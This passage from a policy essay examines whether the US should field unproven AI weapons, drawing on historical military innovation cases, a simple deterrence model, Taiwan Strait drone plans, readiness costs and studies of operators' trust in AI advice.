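The army suffered for this in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. At Bir el Gubi in November 1941, a British armoured brigade charged dug-in Italian guns with little infantry or artillery support and lost dozens of tanks. A tank crew can barely see a small gun in the sand, but artillery can shell it and infantry can capture it. The Germans had also built tank divisions, but they kept infantry and guns alongside the tanks. At El Alamein in October 1942, the British went back to an older method, with almost 900 guns firing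 in support while infantry and engineers opened paths through the minefields.

Searle gives a different explanation in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*. He finds that British tank doctrine was coherent and innovative until 1935, and that the trouble began when the army suppressed its new tank manual and chose to mechanise the cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. If he is right, the British suffered from abandoning a good idea halfway, not from too much innovation. Kuo's single case also cannot show how often innovation does harm. But it does suggest asking what an army would give up to pay for any new weapon, and how long it would take to get that back. An army that adds AI drones and keeps its artillery is not making the gamble Kuo describes.

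### The torpedo the Navy did not believe in

In 1940 an informant gave the American naval attaché in Tokyo details of the Type 93, a new Japanese torpedo that used compressed oxygen. Naval intelligence considered the source impeccable. The Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because it did not think Japan could have built a better torpedo than America's and thought compressed oxygen was too dangerous to use.

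The report was correct. Ordinary torpedoes burned their fuel with air, which is mostly nitrogen. The Type 93 used pure oxygen, so it had a much longer range and left only a faint trail of bubbles. It could travel 22 nautical miles at 35 knots, while American ships usually fired their torpedoes from within 5 miles. Type 93s sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers and killed more than 3,100 American sailors, according to Cox. In most cases the American crews believed they were out of range.

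The Navy had been slow to improve its torpedoes. It had tried oxygen too, but the motor burned out in a 1931 trial. By 1937 its researchers had a hydrogen peroxide torpedo that ran almost four times as far as the standard version. They had built only six experimental models by the attack on Pearl Harbor, and then Newport was too busy making existing torpedoes to continue until 1943. The Navy had also severely cut realistic night training after seven destroyers ran aground in the dark in 1923. The Japanese accepted such dangers and practised at night for years.

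The lack of a matching torpedo probably did the Americans less harm than their mistaken belief about Japan's. A better American torpedo would not have protected a cruiser whose captain thought the enemy was too far away to hit it. American destroyers had instructions to attack with their guns first, and the Japanese aimed torpedoes at the flashes. Changing those instructions would have taken almost no resources, and the Americans had radar to help them. In August 1943, at Vella Gulf, American destroyers finally succeeded in a surprise torpedo attack at night, using the torpedoes they already had. Japanese skill at night fighting, as well as the Type 93, contributed to the American losses.

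Japan developed its Type 93 oxygen torpedo slowly. The work lasted from the early 1920s until 1935, through several accidental explosions, and included firing live torpedoes at real ships to make sure they worked. Even so, the torpedo endangered the ships that carried it. At Midway the cruiser Mogami threw its torpedoes overboard and survived heavy bombing, while the Mikuma kept its own and sank after they exploded.

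### Who gains from being first?

The first force to field a new weapon may surprise its enemy and gets a head start in learning to use it. A later adopter can copy what worked and avoid some of the expensive mistakes. Whether it is better to be first depends largely on how hard the weapon is to copy.

American submarines benefited from adopting electric torpedoes, which leave no trail of bubbles, after Germany did. The Navy had started work on its own in 1915 but gave up in 1931, after losing its test model on the firing range for two years. It later obtained a German electric torpedo and in March 1942 asked the manufacturer Westinghouse to copy it. Test models of the copy, the Mark 18, were ready within four months. In the last six months of the war, at least 65% of the torpedoes that American submarines fired were Mark 18s. The Mark 18 also had faults, and in October 1944 the submarine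 Tang sank when one of its own circled back and hit it.

Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how quickly an innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must change its organisation to use it. If an innovation is cheap and fits existing habits, rivals soon adopt it and the first user's advantage is brief. If it requires new careers and training and reduces senior officers' influence, many rivals will fail to adopt it even when they can afford it, and the advantage can last for decades. The first user can also lose its lead by failing to make these changes. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were better at using carriers.

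Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become so complex that stealing the plans is no longer enough to copy them. Much of the necessary knowledge comes from the experience of engineers and workers, and a small error in one part can ruin the whole machine. Before the First World War, Germany quickly built battleships to match Britain's revolutionary Dreadnought, but a century later China struggled to match America's F-22 fighter, even with spying. The US Navy had a similar problem earlier, within its own country. When a new factory in Illinois began making the destroyers' torpedo in 1943, production was slow and the first torpedoes were full of defects, partly because key details existed only in the memories and notebooks of Newport's foremen.

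Both theories suggest that the advantage of being first will differ greatly among AI weapons. A small self-guiding drone uses commercial parts and a compact program, and one soldier can learn to fly it, so a lead in such drones may last only months. A system like Maven also needs sensors, secure networks, well-organised data and commanders who have changed how they work, all of which China would find much harder to copy than the software. Unlike the F-22, however, an AI model can be copied in working form by stealing its files, although using the copy well still takes skill, computers and suitable data.

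### Reorganising around AI

Morgan Plummer argues in *The Case for Caution* (2025) that the US military should use AI widely but should not yet reorganise itself around it. He is a former army officer and defence official who works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. His main example is the "Pentomic" army of the 1950s. Expecting to fight with small nuclear weapons, the US Army replaced its regiments with battle groups that could spread out to survive. It then found the weapons politically unusable and the battle groups too small for a long fight. In the early 2000s, the army began redesigning itself again, around a planned family of automated and unmanned vehicles called Future Combat Systems. By Plummer's account, it spent tens of billions of dollars on the programme, then cancelled it because the technology did not mature.

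Plummer thinks AI could go the same way because it is still brittle. In one test, marines hid in a cardboard box and reached an autonomous weapon undetected. He wants the Pentagon to use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration, replace its outdated computer systems, and let small units experiment. He would not let an AI system help choose or strike targets until an independent team had tried to break it. Plummer wanted to delay reorganisations like Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command.

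The strongest reply is an earlier book by the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich. *The Origins of Victory* (2023) argues that new technology gives only a potential advantage, and that the winner is the force that first turns it into a new way of fighting. This takes years of experiment and reorganisation, so an army that waits for the technology to mature may start reorganising when its rival has nearly finished. *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, Overy's (2024) review of the book, calls this long contest between states a game of "catch-up".

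Each side has chosen historical cases that suit its argument. Plummer lists revolutions that failed, and Krepinevich studies ones that succeeded. Academic research has also leaned towards successes. Adam Grissom reviewed the field in 2006 and found that scholars treated reforms as innovations only if they had made forces more effective. Without a count of both successes and failures, nobody can say how often an early reorganisation succeeds.

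The US Navy's development of aircraft carriers suggests that the two men disagree less than they seem to. In war games in the late 1920s, Navy carriers carried out a mock surprise attack on the Panama Canal. The Navy responded by designing faster battleships that could keep up with carriers. It kept its existing battleships, and when war came it had officers who had practised with carriers for more than a decade. Plummer's experimental units could do the same for AI if they are large enough to teach the rest of the force, and if their results affect what it buys.

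### How far torpedoes resemble software

Most of the delay in fixing the Mark 14 torpedo came before the Navy acknowledged its faults. The Navy needed nearly eight months of war to accept that the torpedo ran too deep and 18 to switch off the magnetic exploder. Once tests had shown what was wrong with the contact mechanism, crews had the new part within about a month. Engineers can correct software far faster than the Navy could rebuild thousands of torpedoes, but faster repairs would not have saved much time while the Bureau of Ordnance was still blaming the crews.

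AI weapons could shorten the argument by recording what they see and do. A drone that sends back video until impact gives engineers better evidence than a captain's glimpse through a periscope. But jamming can cut off the video, and the drone usually destroys its memory when it explodes. Those who read the records must also be willing to believe them, and a supplier or programme office has the same reasons to defend its product as the Bureau had.

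Some of the Mark 14's errors were also easier to work around than an AI weapon's are likely to be. Once submariners knew that it ran 10 feet too deep, they could set it 10 feet shallower. A drone that mistakes ambulances for army trucks only in certain light has no such simple fix. The United States had time, too. It could survive 21 months of bad torpedoes because the war lasted almost four years and its shipyards kept producing submarines. In a three-week war, it might not find the fault before the fighting ended.

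The speed of software updates is also a danger. A bad update can put the same fault into every drone in an hour, while a bad batch of torpedo firing pins reaches submarines one shipment at a time. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the machines could not restart properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

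## Does an unproven AI weapon deter an attack?

Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes about a weapon, which may be far from the truth. In 1940 the US Navy dismissed a correct report about Japan's long-range torpedo, which later sank 16 American ships. A weapon like that can win battles, but it cannot deter an enemy who doesn't believe in it. A drone that would fail in its first battle, however, may prevent that battle if the enemy expects it to work.

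### The attacker's decision

Suppose a state is deciding whether to invade an island. Call its chance of success p, its gain from winning V and its cost from losing C. By attacking it gains pV on average and loses (1 − p)C, compared with staying at home. The attack is worthwhile if pV is larger than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (V + C).

If V and C are equal, the state attacks when its chance of success is above 50%. The formula shows how confident an attacker must be in a weapon for it to change the attacker's decision, although no government decides on war by formula and nobody can measure what Taiwan is worth to China.

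In an invented example, the island's mines, artillery and missiles leave the attacker a 60% chance of success, so it invades. The island then adds AI drones. If the drones work, the attacker's chance falls to 30%. If they fail, it stays at 60%. Call q the probability that the attacker gives to the drones working. Its overall chance of success is then

p = 0.3q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.3q,

which is below 50% once q is more than one-third. The drones can therefore prevent an invasion even if the attacker thinks they will probably fail. If it gives them a 40% chance of working, it expects a 48% chance of success and stays at home.

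Now suppose the island paid for the drones by scrapping some of its artillery and missiles. If the drones fail, the attacker's chance of success is 75%, so p = 0.75 − 0.45q. The attacker stays at home only if q is above about 56%. An attacker who gives the drones a 40% chance of working expects a 57% chance of success, and invades. If the attacker gives them less than a one-in-three chance, the island is worse off than before it bought any drones.

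The belief needed also depends on how much the attacker wants to win:

| Gain from winning, compared with the cost of losing | Chance of success needed to attack | Belief that prevents an attack if drones are an addition | Belief that prevents an attack if drones replace proven forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 67% | None needed | 19% |
| Equal | 50% | 33% | 56% |
| Double | 33% | 89% | 93% |
| Triple | 25% | No belief is enough | No belief is enough |

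If the attacker would gain only half as much from winning as it would lose from defeat, the island's proven forces were already enough to deter it. Replacing some of them with drones makes the island's safety depend on what the attacker thinks of the drones. If the attacker would gain three times as much as it would lose, even drones that certainly work do not prevent the attack, because the attacker will accept a 30% chance of winning.

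So far the attacker has had to guess whether the weapons work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the added drones contain a disabling fault. If V and C are equal, an attacker who knows only those odds expects a 45% chance of success and does not invade. But an attacker who can find out whether the fault is there will invade whenever it is. Finding out may be easier with AI than with older weapons, because an attacker who steals one copy of the model can test it thousands of times in private.

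### What shapes the attacker's belief

Combat is the most persuasive evidence, because the weapon's owner cannot choose the conditions. *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a CNAS study (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2026), recounts that Ukrainian drone boats have sunk large Russian warships, and any navy planning a landing has to take that seriously. Failures in combat also count, and Chinese officers can read in the newspapers that Ukrainian soldiers gave up on Anduril's Altius attack drone. Demonstrations are weaker evidence, because the owner chooses the weather, the target and which footage to release. The Pentagon discounted much of the AI on display at China's Zhuhai air show, and the PLA has the same reason to discount American displays.

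Revealing more about a weapon can make it less useful. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) describes a trade-off between the political benefit of revealing a secret capability and the military benefit of hiding it. Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), explains that a new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but some capabilities may stop working once the enemy understands them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability. A state can also announce that it has a secret capability without giving details, but its rival will suspect a bluff.

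AI weapons fall somewhere between tanks and submarine tracking in how much effectiveness they lose when an enemy learns about them. A drone's warhead explodes whether or not the enemy knows about it, but demonstrating the drone may make it less able to recognise ships, because the demonstration can help an enemy disguise them.

Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it with a duplicate and if the rival may struggle to counter it. This favors revealing AI weapons, since a developer can retrain a model that the enemy has learned to fool. But a rival who knows about the retraining would also know that last year's demonstration tested a different model.

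Deception can sometimes let a country show that a weapon works without revealing how. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false information about how. An army could release film of its drones hitting ships in fog and mislead rivals about the sensors.

Secrecy can also weaken the weapon itself. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, points out that a hidden weapon is likely to perform badly if its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. The Mark 14 torpedo's secret exploder had this problem. Holmes also recalls that Soviet warships, which carried their missiles and guns in plain view, looked more fearsome than better American ships, which kept missiles inside the hull. AI is even harder than a warship to judge by its appearance.

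A state can wait for a crisis before revealing a weapon. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, writes that states might do this as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a test of nerve, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. But a rival that suspects weakness may be more inclined to attack, and its troops may already be at sea by the time the state reveals the weapon.

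Words alone carry little weight, because every defender has a reason to claim that its weapons work. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) examines how states can make such claims believable by accepting a cost. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET applied the four mechanisms to AI:

- A government *ties its hands* with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test its models.
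- It *sinks costs* by spending money up front, for example on test ranges.
- It accepts *instalment costs*, which it will pay in future, such as the cost of continued verification.
- It accepts *reducible costs*, which it pays now but may later recover, as with investment in models that people can interpret.

CSET wrote mainly about how to show intentions, such as a wish to keep AI under control. But a costly test programme is also evidence that a weapon works, since a state with a useless drone would gain little from hundreds of trials that rivals might observe. By this reasoning, the Pentagon's cuts to its testing office may reduce the deterrent value of its new weapons. Taking its test reports offline makes it harder for China to find specific faults, but Chinese analysts may then assume that there are many.

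A threat to let machines retaliate automatically is especially hard to prove. Some scholars think such threats deter strongly because no leader can back down at the last moment. But *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) argues that many weapons can switch between modes with more and less human control. A rival cannot tell which mode is on, so it may not believe the threat.

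Exaggerating a weapon's abilities deters an attacker only until the exaggeration is exposed. Satellites exposed Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles, and in October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, announced that American forces could strike back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. Khrushchev could no longer benefit from the bluff. The owner of an AI weapon takes a similar risk if it exaggerates what the weapon can do. In the example where the island adds drones to its existing forces, a scandal that lowers the attacker's belief that the drones work from 50% to 20% raises its expected chance of success from 45% to 54%, which is enough to make it invade.

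### The defender's confidence, and its allies'

The defender also has to decide how far to rely on the weapon. A president who doubts its drones may make concessions in a crisis, or leave the drones in storage when the landing craft set out. Kuntz (2025) argues in the CSIS report *Artificial Intelligence and War* that unless the United States can predict the effects of its AI weapons, it can "neither confidently nor responsibly rely on the deterrence or warfighting benefits". Kuntz found that individual Pentagon programmes sometimes measured accuracy very well, but saw no sign of department-wide measures that commanders could use to make decisions.

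Kuntz most wants a network that would find hundreds or thousands of targets across a theatre of war, assign a weapon to each and fire. China's forces are only about 100 miles from Taiwan, so such a network, perhaps running without human approval of each shot, might be the only way to respond to an invasion in time. Kuntz found no public sign of a network near that scale, so its first real test could come only after it had failed to deter an invasion.

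An attacker that overestimates the drones creates a different danger. Suppose the island has replaced some of its proven forces with drones, and the attacker gives the drones a 60% chance of working when the true chance is 20%. The attacker expects a 48% chance of success and does not invade, which the island's leaders take as proof that they chose well. But the attacker's real chance of success is 66%, and it may invade if it learns this.

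Allies also need to be convinced that the weapon works, since an attacker that expects them to stay out will rate its chances higher. They may not see the classified test results. If Japan's leaders doubted that American drones would work, they might refuse to let the drones operate from Japanese bases, or spend their money on their own missiles. Konaev and colleagues add that an ally whose forces cannot keep up with AI-assisted decisions may struggle to fight alongside those that can, and that worries about security and privacy could hinder cooperation.

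### Drones in the Taiwan Strait

The US military has talked since 2023 of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" for an invading fleet, according to *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a US Naval War College study of Chinese reactions. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, said he would use uncrewed weapons to make the invaders "utterly miserable for a month" while other forces got ready. He kept the details classified and added that drones alone would not be enough, the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reported. Taiwan now has its own plan to surround the island with drones in the air, on the water and underwater, according to The Wall Street Journal's *See the Drone ‘Hellscape’ That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China* (4 December 2026).

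Pettyjohn and Campbell have published the most detailed proposal. Their defence would start about 80 kilometres from Taiwan, where long-range drones, drone boats and underwater drones would attack the fleet alongside cruise missiles. Between 40 and 5 kilometres out, mines would slow the landing craft while attack drones struck them in groups of 15 to 20. Over the last 5 kilometres, which take about ten minutes to cross, soldiers on shore would use small drones, rockets and short-range missiles. The landing troops would face more mines and drones on the beach.

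Many of the long-range weapons would be autonomous. Because Chinese jamming would probably cut their radio links, Taiwan would send them towards the fleet and let them attack any ship they met. Some underwater drones would let the first few ships pass to try to hit a more valuable one. A model that attacks any ship doesn't have to tell a troop carrier from a freighter, so this may be one of the easier jobs for an autonomous weapon. But the weapons would also endanger any neutral merchant ship in the area.

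The study's estimate suggests that the drones would work best alongside proven weapons. By its calculation, a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles could damage about ten ships, while the drones alone would hit two or three. The drones are valuable partly because Chinese ships would have to use up interceptors on them. Even a drone that cannot recognise a ship may help the Harpoons get through, as long as it flies towards the fleet and the Chinese crews can't tell that it is harmless.

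Ten ships is a small loss for a navy with more than 140 major warships, but an invasion also depends on transport. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China's amphibious ships can land 19,000 troops in one trip. Landing 100,000 would take six trips if no ships were lost. If the fleet lost 20% of its remaining capacity on each round trip, it could not land more than 95,000, however many trips it made. This calculation leaves out aircraft and the civilian ships that China plans to requisition, but it shows why many unreliable drones could still prevent a landing, provided that they don't all fail together.

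Chinese ships would probably use reflectors and false heat and radio signals to draw fire, and if the weapons all ran the same model, these decoys might fool all of them at once. The war in Ukraine is also an imperfect guide, because weapons in the outer part of the strait would have to fly farther than small front-line drones and cope with rough seas.

Most of the drones also don't exist yet. Taiwan wants more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 drone boats, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. Pettyjohn and Campbell put Taiwan's output at only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year. At that rate, 200,000 would take at least 20 years. They also found that Taiwan trained mostly for basic flying and had no overall plan for combining drones with its other weapons.

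Taiwan has been slow to fund its drones. Blanchard (2026) reported in *Taiwan needs a 'hornet's nest' of drones to deter conflict* that parliament passed only two-thirds of an extra defence budget of about $40 billion in May 2026 and reserved it for American arms. The government then proposed a package of about $6.6 billion for drones, and the main opposition party proposed a slightly higher limit but wanted the money to come from the ordinary budget. Raymond Greene, the senior American diplomat in Taiwan, said in a speech that nothing would deter conflict more effectively than a "hornet's nest" of drones, but Chinese planners can follow the budget dispute too.

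Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to buy drones rather than expensive equipment such as fighter jets. Whether this exchange would be risky, like the one in the invented example, depends on what the jets would do in a war. If Chinese missiles would destroy most of them on the first day, Taiwan would lose little by buying fewer. Buying fewer mines or mobile anti-ship missiles would be much riskier, because the drones need them.

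China has reacted partly with contempt. Its defence ministry spokesman said that Americans who promoted the plan should "prepare to burn in hell". But Easton finds that many Chinese military experts take large numbers of cheap drones seriously, and some also regard the American plan as a ploy to weaken China's resolve. He judges that the idea disturbs the Chinese authorities but has probably not convinced them that the Americans have made it work. Sharman (2026), who directs the institute that published the study, similarly thinks they may doubt that the US military can turn it into an effective force. The Pentagon gave them reason to doubt this when it fell well short of its target for cheap drones in 2025.

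Chinese experts have suggested putting lasers on ships, improving electronic warfare and attacking American supply lines. Mahnken argues in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal a capability partly to make rivals spend money on defences against it. China might then waste money on lasers, but if the lasers work, it will be more confident that it can cross the strait.

Even a very effective drone force would mainly deter a landing on Taiwan. China could still blockade the island or bombard it from the mainland, and drones waiting for landing craft would do little to stop either. But preventing an invasion would matter a great deal, because Pettyjohn and Campbell consider it the only option that would guarantee China control of Taiwan.

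### Can proven forces deter a rival with more AI?

A rival with more AI may have a better chance of winning, but it must still consider the cost of war. Suppose again that V and C are equal, and that any invasion, successful or not, has a one-in-200 chance of provoking nuclear retaliation that would cost the attacker 100 times V. This risk adds an average cost of half of V, so the attacker now needs a 75% chance of success instead of 50%. AI that raised the attacker's chance of success from 40% to 70% would not change its decision. If the chance of retaliation were one in 50, invading would not be worthwhile even if victory were certain.

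Nuclear deterrence by punishment requires weapons that can survive a surprise attack. Sisson (2021) argues in *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence* that new technologies strain it without overturning it. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. A 2019 RAND survey of 267 types of uncrewed boat and underwater vehicle, cited by Konaev and colleagues, found that most were fairly small and slow. Most of those meant for hunting submarines or for security could only detect and identify a target.

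Conventional American aircraft, submarines and missiles may deter China without any new AI weapon. Wuthnow (2025), in *Taming the Hegemon*, found that PLA analysts have assumed for decades that the United States would intervene in a war over Taiwan, possibly with strikes on the Chinese mainland. They kept this assumption even as Chinese observers increasingly saw American power as declining.

The rival's AI is unproven too. Suppose it would raise the rival's chance of success from 40% to 70% if it worked and do nothing if it failed. Without the threat of nuclear retaliation, and with V and C equal, the rival should attack only if it thinks its AI has more than a one-in-three chance of working. The worries of Chinese specialists about poor data and weak testing may therefore make an attack less likely. But software that gives leaders too favourable a picture of their own forces could make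 one more likely.

The case for relying on proven forces has several weak points. The RAND survey is seven years old, and both AI and uncrewed vehicles have improved since. Long and Green's 2015 article *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* showed that submarines and mobile missiles were easier to find than most scholars believed, because American intelligence had considerable success tracking them during and after the Cold War. If AI makes them even easier to find, a state may fear losing its missiles in a surprise attack, which gives it a reason to fire them early.

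Nuclear threats are also hard to believe when the stakes are small or when they are made to protect an ally. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and the United States has long refused to say whether it would defend the island. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe Trump as more equivocal than Joe Biden, who repeatedly promised to help, and note that the Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy does not mention Taiwan by name. If Chinese leaders put the chance of nuclear retaliation at one in 10,000, the success rate they need to justify an attack rises only from 50% to 50.5%. The PLA assumes that America would intervene, but this is prudent planning and does not prove that its leaders expect intervention or fear it enough not to attack.

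The most serious weakness of relying on proven forces is that they may have been proven against an enemy that no longer exists. Kuntz argues that Chinese missiles, aircraft and sensors now endanger the aircraft carriers, ports and airfields on which American plans depend. The United States spent months moving troops to the Persian Gulf before the 1991 war, and Kuntz doubts that a capable enemy would allow this today. American forces might reach Taiwan only after the decisive battles. Kuntz therefore wants AI weapons urgently, despite thinking that the Pentagon cannot yet predict how well they will work.

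Some of the remedies need no AI. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend hardened shelters, camouflage, decoys and mobile launchers to help Taiwan's forces survive the first missile strikes, and these measures could also make AI targeting less accurate. But proven forces may be unable to find and hit hundreds of ships within a few hours without AI.

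## What does each option do to readiness?

Proven forces are useful only if they can fight when ordered, and keeping them ready is already hard. In fiscal year 2024, the US Army and Air Force missed their availability goals for 25 of 27 aircraft types, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2026), its testimony to the Senate in March. GAO found that American readiness had declined over two decades, partly because the armed forces were maintaining old weapons while buying new ones. Fielding AI weapons early adds to that work immediately. Waiting spares units the extra work for now, but gives their soldiers little practice with weapons they may soon have to use or face.

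### What counts as ready

American commanders regularly report on their units' people, training, equipment and supplies, and on which essential tasks each unit can perform. For equipment, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes four measures that the law requires: the share of weapons able to perform a mission, the share of time a weapon is operable, how well it does its job, and its chance of working for a set period without failing.

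Nobody knows the chance of failure for a weapon that cannot be fully assured. A drone company with full crews, charged batteries and a recent exercise could honestly report that it was ready, even if its drones could not recognise a tank in fog.

Politicians also use "readiness" both narrowly, to mean the present state of training and maintenance, and broadly, to include how large and modern the force is. The Pentagon's 2017 budget request favoured new equipment and its 2018 request favoured training and repairs, but it justified both as improving readiness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Readiness*. Hegseth could therefore buy thousands of drones and truthfully say he had improved readiness, even if fewer units could fight next month.

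The two kinds of readiness compete in the short run because they need the same mechanics, training ranges and time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness* explains that soldiers' skills fade without practice and that units have to repeat part of their training when they change equipment.

Suppose an army has 40 battalions, and each needs three months to learn to use a new AI drone, during which it cannot deploy. If all 40 train at once, none is ready for three months. If ten train at a time, 30 are always available and training takes a year. If two train at a time, 38 are always available, but training takes five years. If a serious fault appears after one year, the army that trained ten at a time has retrained all 40 battalions on the faulty drone, while the army that trained two at a time has retrained eight.

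### The money

The Pentagon's 2027 budget plan has $190 billion for "core readiness", which includes flying hours, large combat exercises and maintenance. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth asked in October 2026 for $50 billion to expand autonomous and robotic systems. That is more than a quarter of the core readiness budget, although the money would not necessarily come out of it. Hegseth wants Congress to provide the money through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority.

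If Congress refuses the money, the Pentagon may cut other weapons before it cuts training. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that the Pentagon was seeking $350 billion through reconciliation. Without it, officials would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on drones. Kuo warned about this kind of trade of proven forces for unproven ones. Whether the cuts would do harm depends on which weapons officials choose, and they had not yet decided.

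Even if Congress agrees, a single large payment is a poor way to fund drones. A drone that the Army buys in 2027 will still need batteries, software and a trained crew in 2029. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on munitions, drones and readiness needs steady yearly increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it.

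### What early fielding asks of a unit

The F-35 fighter shows what can happen when an air force accepts equipment before the software is ready, although it is not an AI weapon. Delays to an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3 stopped deliveries for about a year. The Pentagon then accepted new jets with interim software that limited them to basic training flights. They still could not fly in combat at the time of a June 2026 GAO audit, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*.

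Pilots could practise in the unfinished jets, but those jets lowered the fleet's readiness. In fiscal year 2025, only about one F-35 in four was ready for all its missions at any given time. Air Force officials blamed the unfinished jets, corrosion and a shortage of parts. The programme office estimated that fixing the fleet's readiness could cost $13.7 billion over five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

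Small AI drones should need fewer spare parts, since a crew can throw away a broken one. But they add jobs, such as charging and storing batteries, loading software and working out whether a drone missed because of a dirty lens or a faulty model. Skilled technicians are already scarce. GAO reported that only two people were trained to do one type of maintenance on the B-2 bomber. In its survey of the Navy, 63% of ships' second-in-command officers said it was moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors they had. If a ship receives ten drones and no extra sailors, its crew has to leave other work undone.

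Software updates also take up training time. Suppose a crew needs a week to learn how each new model behaves. The crew then spends four weeks a year on this training if a new model arrives every three months, and 12 if one arrives every month. Skipping the training saves time but leaves the crew expecting the updated drone to make the same mistakes as before.

AI tools also need secure network access to receive video and updates, which can delay them further. When official tools arrive late, soldiers may find their own, which Kreps calls "shadow" adoption. Ukrainian soldiers used WhatsApp and Telegram to coordinate operations because the apps were convenient. In September 2024 Ukraine banned Telegram on official devices, warning that Russia could use it to track movements and adjust missile strikes. Kreps recommends giving units approved tools for common jobs so they have less reason to improvise.

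Fast fielding also leaves less time to practice for network failures. Kreps describes an American soldier in a Pacific exercise who paired a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone, a tactic the Army had no training for. It worked, but nobody was jamming the drones. Allies who adopt AI at different speeds may also struggle to coordinate. One team might fire as soon as its software recommends a target, while its partner waits for a person to review the same recommendation.

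### How much operators trust the machine

Soldiers can rely on an AI system too much or too little, and training affects both. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice from an AI system. Each participant had to decide whether the aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy.

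After five practice rounds, participants identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right, and also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for those with moderate knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. A short introductory course could therefore make soldiers trust AI more without teaching them when it fails.

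That conclusion needs some caution. Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone, so people with more AI background may have differed in other ways. Changing an answer is also sensible when the advice is right. And few participants knew much about AI (only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly), so the 16% figure depends heavily on the curve fitted to the data.

Another result may matter more for training. Participants who got all five practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. People who can recognise aircraft themselves have less need to defer to the software, which is a reason to teach soldiers that skill before giving them the software.

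Military training may help too. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey participants. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

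The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two. So trained officers may adjust their trust sensibly if they get honest test results, but for a weapon that cannot be fully assured, those results are too weak to guide them. The study can't prove that training caused the difference, since the cadets also did much better in the practice rounds and took the survey three years after the public did.

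The study's evidence on distrust is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. But their count for cadets covers 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, many of these "rejections" came from cadets whose first answers were already right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

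Better evidence of distrust comes from the battlefield, where Ukrainian soldiers stopped using the Altius drone after it crashed and missed its targets. Even if the developer fixes the drone within a month, soldiers who saw it fail may still refuse to use it, and the army then has to store and maintain it anyway.

People who trust a good system lose practice at what it does for them. The US Navy cut back on teaching navigation by the stars in the 2000s because satellite navigation was so reliable. It later revived the training, partly because it feared an enemy would jam or hack the satellites.

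When people rely on automation, some of their skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of its position and deciding what to do next. A drone pilot who relies on automatic guidance may similarly still steer well but lose the habit of asking whether the target makes sense. Regular exercises with the AI switched off would help, but they take up training days that the unit also needs to learn the AI.

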